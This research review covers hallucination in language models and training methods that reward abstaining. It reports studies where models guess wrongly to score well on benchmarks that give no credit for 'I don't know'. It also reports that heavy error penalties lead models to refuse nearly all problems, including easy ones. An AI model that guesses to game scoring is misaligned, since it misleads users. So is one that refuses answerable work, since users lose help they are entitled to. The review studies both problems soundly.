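A model that wrongly names Sydney as the capital of Australia may still rank Canberra second. When the question is the birthday of someone who hardly appears in its training text, its second choice is just another guess at the date.

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, measured how much probability a model gives to the correct answer when it starts to answer. They added up the probabilities of all the first tokens that could begin an accepted form of that answer:

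$$P_{\text{mass}} = \sum_{v \in S} \pi(v)$$

where $S$ is the set of those tokens. In one example, the correct answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. "Saint", "St" and the other possible openings have a combined probability of 0.50, but the most likely single token is "Mos", the start of "Moscow", at 0.31. A model that always picks the most likely token therefore answers wrongly.

Yeom and colleagues count a wrong answer as a commitment failure if $P_{\text{mass}}$ is at least 0.2. They gave 3,000 short factual questions to each of nine instruction-tuned models (trained to follow requests). The table shows six of the models.

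| Model | Accuracy | Commitment failures, share of wrong answers | Wrong from the first token, share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 8.3% | 16% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29.4% | 32% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 36.4% | 41% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 14.8% | 16% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.8% | 33% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 44.7% | 47% | 10.2% |

The middle column probably overstates how often the models knew the answer. In about 80% of commitment failures, the model began with an acceptable token and then went wrong, for example by answering "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". A high probability for "Adam" is weak evidence that the model favoured Smith. The last column avoids this problem, and its figures are much lower. The biggest Llama model has a larger share of such errors because it made fewer errors of other kinds. It made 170 such errors, and the 8-billion-parameter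 model made 178.

In these stricter cases, the wrong token was on average more likely than all forms of the correct answer combined, by a factor of 1.65 in the largest Qwen model. So the error usually comes from a stronger association with the wrong answer. The Saint Basil's example, where the wrong token ranks first only because the correct answer's probability is split among several wordings, is not typical.

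In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested for knowledge more directly. They wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question describes a scientist in terms that fit both candidates, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. Two separate questions test whether the model knows the deciding fact about each candidate. Hu and colleagues tested four model families, each in two settings, without web search.

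| Model | Reasoning | Error rate | Error rate when it knew both facts | Share of errors where it knew both facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low | 23.9% | 19.0% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 6.2% | 2.6% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Off | 37.2% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | On | 10.6% | 6.0% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 2.5% | 2.0% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 3.1% | 2.6% | 80.4% |
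| GPT-5.2 | Low | 11.8% | 7.9% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 10.3% | 6.2% | 53.0% |

The last column partly reflects how much each model knows. Gemini knew both facts for 97% of the questions, so most of its few errors were bound to be on those questions. The column before it is more informative. DeepSeek without reasoning chose the wrong scientist in a third of the cases where it knew both facts, only slightly less often than in the other cases (41.3%). Reasoning before answering removed most of these errors for Claude and DeepSeek. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, six of the eight settings produced no errors.

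In the experiment, models failed to use facts they could state. Hu and colleagues infer that associations common in training text cause these failures, but they could not inspect that text. A preference for famous names does not explain the errors, since every model erred less often when the wrong scientist was the more famous one.

Models made similar errors on a set of 500 everyday questions in which the prompt includes the detail that decides the answer. A typical trick question is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Gemini got 3.6% of these questions wrong and DeepSeek 36.4%.

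### Replacing a guess with another guess

Neither study trained a model, so any implications for training are inferred. In the scientist questions, training against the wrong name should help, because the right name is the only alternative and the model often has the facts to support it.

When the model doesn't know a birthday, as in the earlier example, removing even 300 wrong dates does little to raise the probability of the right date or of abstaining. If "I don't know" starts at 1% and the other answers keep their proportions, it rises only to 5.4%, and wrong dates still have 93% of the probability.

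Training on thousands of people's birthdays might do better, because answers that the model represents as similar can lose probability together. All dates might then become less likely at once, and "I don't know" would become more likely. But this would only work if the model already gives "I don't know" some probability and training doesn't penalize that answer the way ordinary RLVR does.

### When answering pays

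Ordinary benchmark scoring favours a model that guesses over one that abstains, as the earlier comparison showed. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gives only partial credit.

A penalty for errors changes this. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $L$. If the model is right with probability $p$, answering earns on average

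$$p - L(1-p)$$

which is positive only when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

With no penalty for wrong answers, a model maximizes its expected score by always answering. With a penalty of 1, it should answer only when its chance of being right is above 50%. The threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9. (The 2025 preprint lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.) A model with a 60% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by answering when the penalty is 1, and loses 0.6 when it is 3. Like the proper scoring rules discussed earlier, this makes honesty the best strategy, but the model only has to decide whether to answer, not state its confidence as a number.

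The incentive works only if the model can distinguish its likely errors from its likely correct answers. If it can't distinguish a misconception such as "Sydney" from a fact it has learned, training it to abstain on the misconception will also make it abstain on the fact.

### Separate rewards for abstaining

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used GRPO to train models with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Suppose a group of eight answers about an unknown birthday includes seven wrong dates and one "I don't know". If abstentions also got −1, every advantage would be zero. With the three-way reward, "I don't know" gets an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong date gets −0.38. In general, training makes abstaining more likely when a group contains more wrong answers than correct ones. But training can reward an abstention only if the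 group contains one. If a model abstains once in a thousand answers, fewer than 1% of groups of eight will include an abstention.

The researchers trained the model on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested it on CRAG and three other question sets. The table shows average results when the model had no access to documents. Responses that were neither correct nor wrong are abstentions.

| Model | Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstains |
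|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| | Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| | Fine-tuning on "I don't know" | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| | Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| | Right-or-wrong reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| | Fine-tuning on "I don't know" | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% |
| | Three-way reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

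With the right-or-wrong reward, both models learned to stop abstaining and gave more wrong answers than before training. The three-way reward cut wrong answers by more than half for Llama and by almost four fifths for Qwen.

A refusal is needless if the model would have answered correctly, so an exact count would require the model's best guess every time it abstains. Comparing models trained on the three-way reward with those trained on the right-or-wrong reward, which almost never abstain, gives a rough estimate. For Llama, the three-way reward replaced 42.8 percentage points of wrong answers and 5.7 points of correct ones with abstentions, so about one in eight of the extra refusals was needless. The share was about one in seven for Qwen, and about one in five for both models when they could consult documents. These are net figures for separately trained models, so the true shares may be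 higher.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. The table shows Llama's results on CRAG with documents, along with the threshold each reward implies.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Correct | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for refusing from −0.5 to 0 removed 7.5 points of wrong answers and only 1.1 points of correct ones. Raising it to +0.5 removed another 3.6 points of wrong answers but 6.1 points of correct ones, so 63% of the additional refusals replaced correct answers. This is roughly as expected, since the higher reward favors refusing even when an answer has a 50% to 75% chance of being right.

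Supervised fine-tuning on "I don't know" can reduce accuracy much more. Wei and colleagues made "I don't know" the target answer for training questions that the model failed in all 256 attempts. The resulting Llama model abstained on 91.3% of GSM8K maths problems, which were not in the training data, and solved 2.4%, down from 83.0% before training. The three-way model solved 84.6% and abstained on 2.7%.

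One result fits the idea that training can help a model give correct answers it already knows. On questions such as "Which is larger, A or B?", the share of wrong answers fell from 39.8% to 16.5% after three-way training. Abstentions rose by only 4 points, while correct answers rose from 49.5% to 68.9%. The reward for correct answers may explain part of this gain, so it isn't clear how much comes from suppressing errors.

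### When a model stops answering

A heavy penalty for errors can make a model abstain on every question. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a model trained on GSM8K problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for errors. Before training, the model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, so a penalty of about 2.3 would have given answering and abstaining the same average reward.

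With a penalty 1.25 times the break-even value, answering is better than abstaining only when accuracy is above about 75%. The model's accuracy passed that level within 40 steps, and it continued to answer 94% of the problems. With a penalty four times the break-even value, accuracy has to be above 90%. The model's accuracy reached 80% in one run and 77% in another, and then it stopped answering within 80 steps. Some of the problems were presumably easy enough to answer with over 90% accuracy, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of abstaining instead of judging each problem.

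A model that answers "I don't know" to everything may be unable to recover. When every answer in a group is "I don't know", all the rewards are equal, so GRPO's reward gradient is zero. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) argues that the pull back towards the reference model can disappear as well, and presents this as a caveat to the error penalties that Kalai and colleagues recommend.

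Other groups have adjusted the reward. *TIAR* (2026) criticizes the fixed 50% threshold and varies the reward for abstaining from +1, when every attempt at a question fails, to −1, when every attempt succeeds. This strengthens the incentives but doesn't move the threshold. The reward for abstaining is still zero when half the attempts succeed, so answering still has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the success rate is above 50%.

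*Abstain-R1* (2026) penalizes needless refusals. On questions that have an answer, "I don't know" earns −1 and a wrong answer earns 0, while on unanswerable questions the model earns points for abstaining and explaining why. This suits questions that lack the information needed to answer them. But when an answer exists and the model doesn't know it, as with a person's birthday, the reward favours guessing.

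A fixed penalty also counts every error as equally bad, although a wrong drug dose matters more than a wrong quiz answer. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that changing the penalty generally requires retraining the model.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, instead put the required confidence in the prompt and scored Qwen3-14B accordingly. None of the changes they tried in reinforcement learning gave a consistent gain. They had more success with a separate selector, a copy of the model trained to predict whether an answer is correct. The system shows the answer only if its predicted chance of being correct is high enough.

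The baseline was a filter based on the original model's judgement of each answer. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the filter let through answers to 20.2% of the questions, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. The selector let through answers to 30.9%, of which 14.5% were wrong. The selector therefore let through correct answers to about 26% of all questions, compared with about 16% for the filter, while wrong answers were near 4.5% for both.

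On a second dataset, NQ-Open, the selector scored worse than always abstaining. The comparison with reinforcement learning is also uneven, because each reinforcement learning run used only 504 questions, while the selector learned from 2,000.

### How often leading models guess

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models from late 2025 on the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark. They report accuracy and a score that subtracts wrong answers from correct ones. The other rates in the table can be calculated from these two figures.

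| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstains | Wrong, as a share of all responses that were not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 86% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 48% |

Three of the four models nearly always guessed when they did not have the right answer. Stating the scoring rule in the prompt helped somewhat. With a stated penalty of 1, their scores rose by 0.03 to 0.20. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by always saying "I don't know".

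Most of these researchers worked at OpenAI, which makes one of the models. The independent firm Artificial Analysis runs a similar test, AA-Omniscience, whose hallucination rate corresponds to the last column of the table. According to the blog Live in the Future, the rate was 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. These figures are second-hand, and all three companies have since released newer models.

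### Are the remaining errors harder to notice?

Training that rewards abstention should mostly remove errors that the model makes inconsistently, because in those cases it has some sign that it may be wrong. Suppose a model makes 100 errors and repeats 30 of them every time someone asks the same question. If training turns 80% of the inconsistent errors and 20% of the repeated ones into abstentions, 38 errors remain, 24 of them repeated. The user sees fewer repeated errors than before, but they now make up 63% of all errors, up from 30%, and the user can't detect them by asking again.

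No study here measured that share before and after training. The closest data come from the SimpleQA experiment, where Kalai and colleagues also asked each question twice and withheld the answer if the same model judged its two responses inconsistent. This reduced GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% to 14% and its correct ones from 49% to 42%. About a third of the errors remained for Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok, compared with two thirds for Claude, which abstained most to begin with. This is what one would expect if abstention first removes the errors a model makes inconsistently, but a comparison of four models that differ in many other ways cannot establish it.

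Known-answer errors seem especially hard to detect this way. Hu and colleagues tested detectors on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's answers about scientists. Three detectors based on uncertainty, including semantic entropy, had AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.58, where 0.50 is chance. Detectors that used the model's internal states reached 0.57 to 0.66.

Post-training may also make models more confident in their errors. Yeom and colleagues looked at answers that were wrong from the first token even though the model gave the correct answer substantial probability. The average probability of the wrong token rose from 0.31 in the smallest instruction-tuned Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest, but stayed near 0.30 in models without instruction tuning. Instruction tuning is not the same as training against errors, however. Wei and colleagues report that although the three-way reward made their model more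 confident overall, it reduced the number of wrong answers given with high confidence.

Readers may also miss errors in long answers if the reasoning looks complete. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate-level economics problems, each with and without a passage that looked relevant but wasn't needed. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points. The next table shows the results, as graded by another model, when the prompt asked for an explanation.

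| | Without the passage | With the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer correct | 62.2% | 49.1% |
| Explanation given | 93.2% | 92.4% |
| Answer follows from the reasoning shown | 85.9% | 84.6% |

The last row combines correct and wrong answers, but it still sets a minimum for the wrong ones. Even if every correct answer followed from its reasoning, at least 70% of the wrong answers given with the passage must have followed from theirs.

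Akimitsu also concludes that models without a reasoning mode repeat their wrong answers more. With the passage, these models' answers became slightly more stable over five attempts while their accuracy fell. This evidence is indirect because the stability measure includes correct answers, and it comes from only five models. The experiment shows that wrong answers can look sound, but it involved no training, so it doesn't show whether training against errors makes them look sounder.

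Outside information makes such errors much easier to catch. When Hu and colleagues gave a fact-checking model the full profiles of both scientists, it separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.987.
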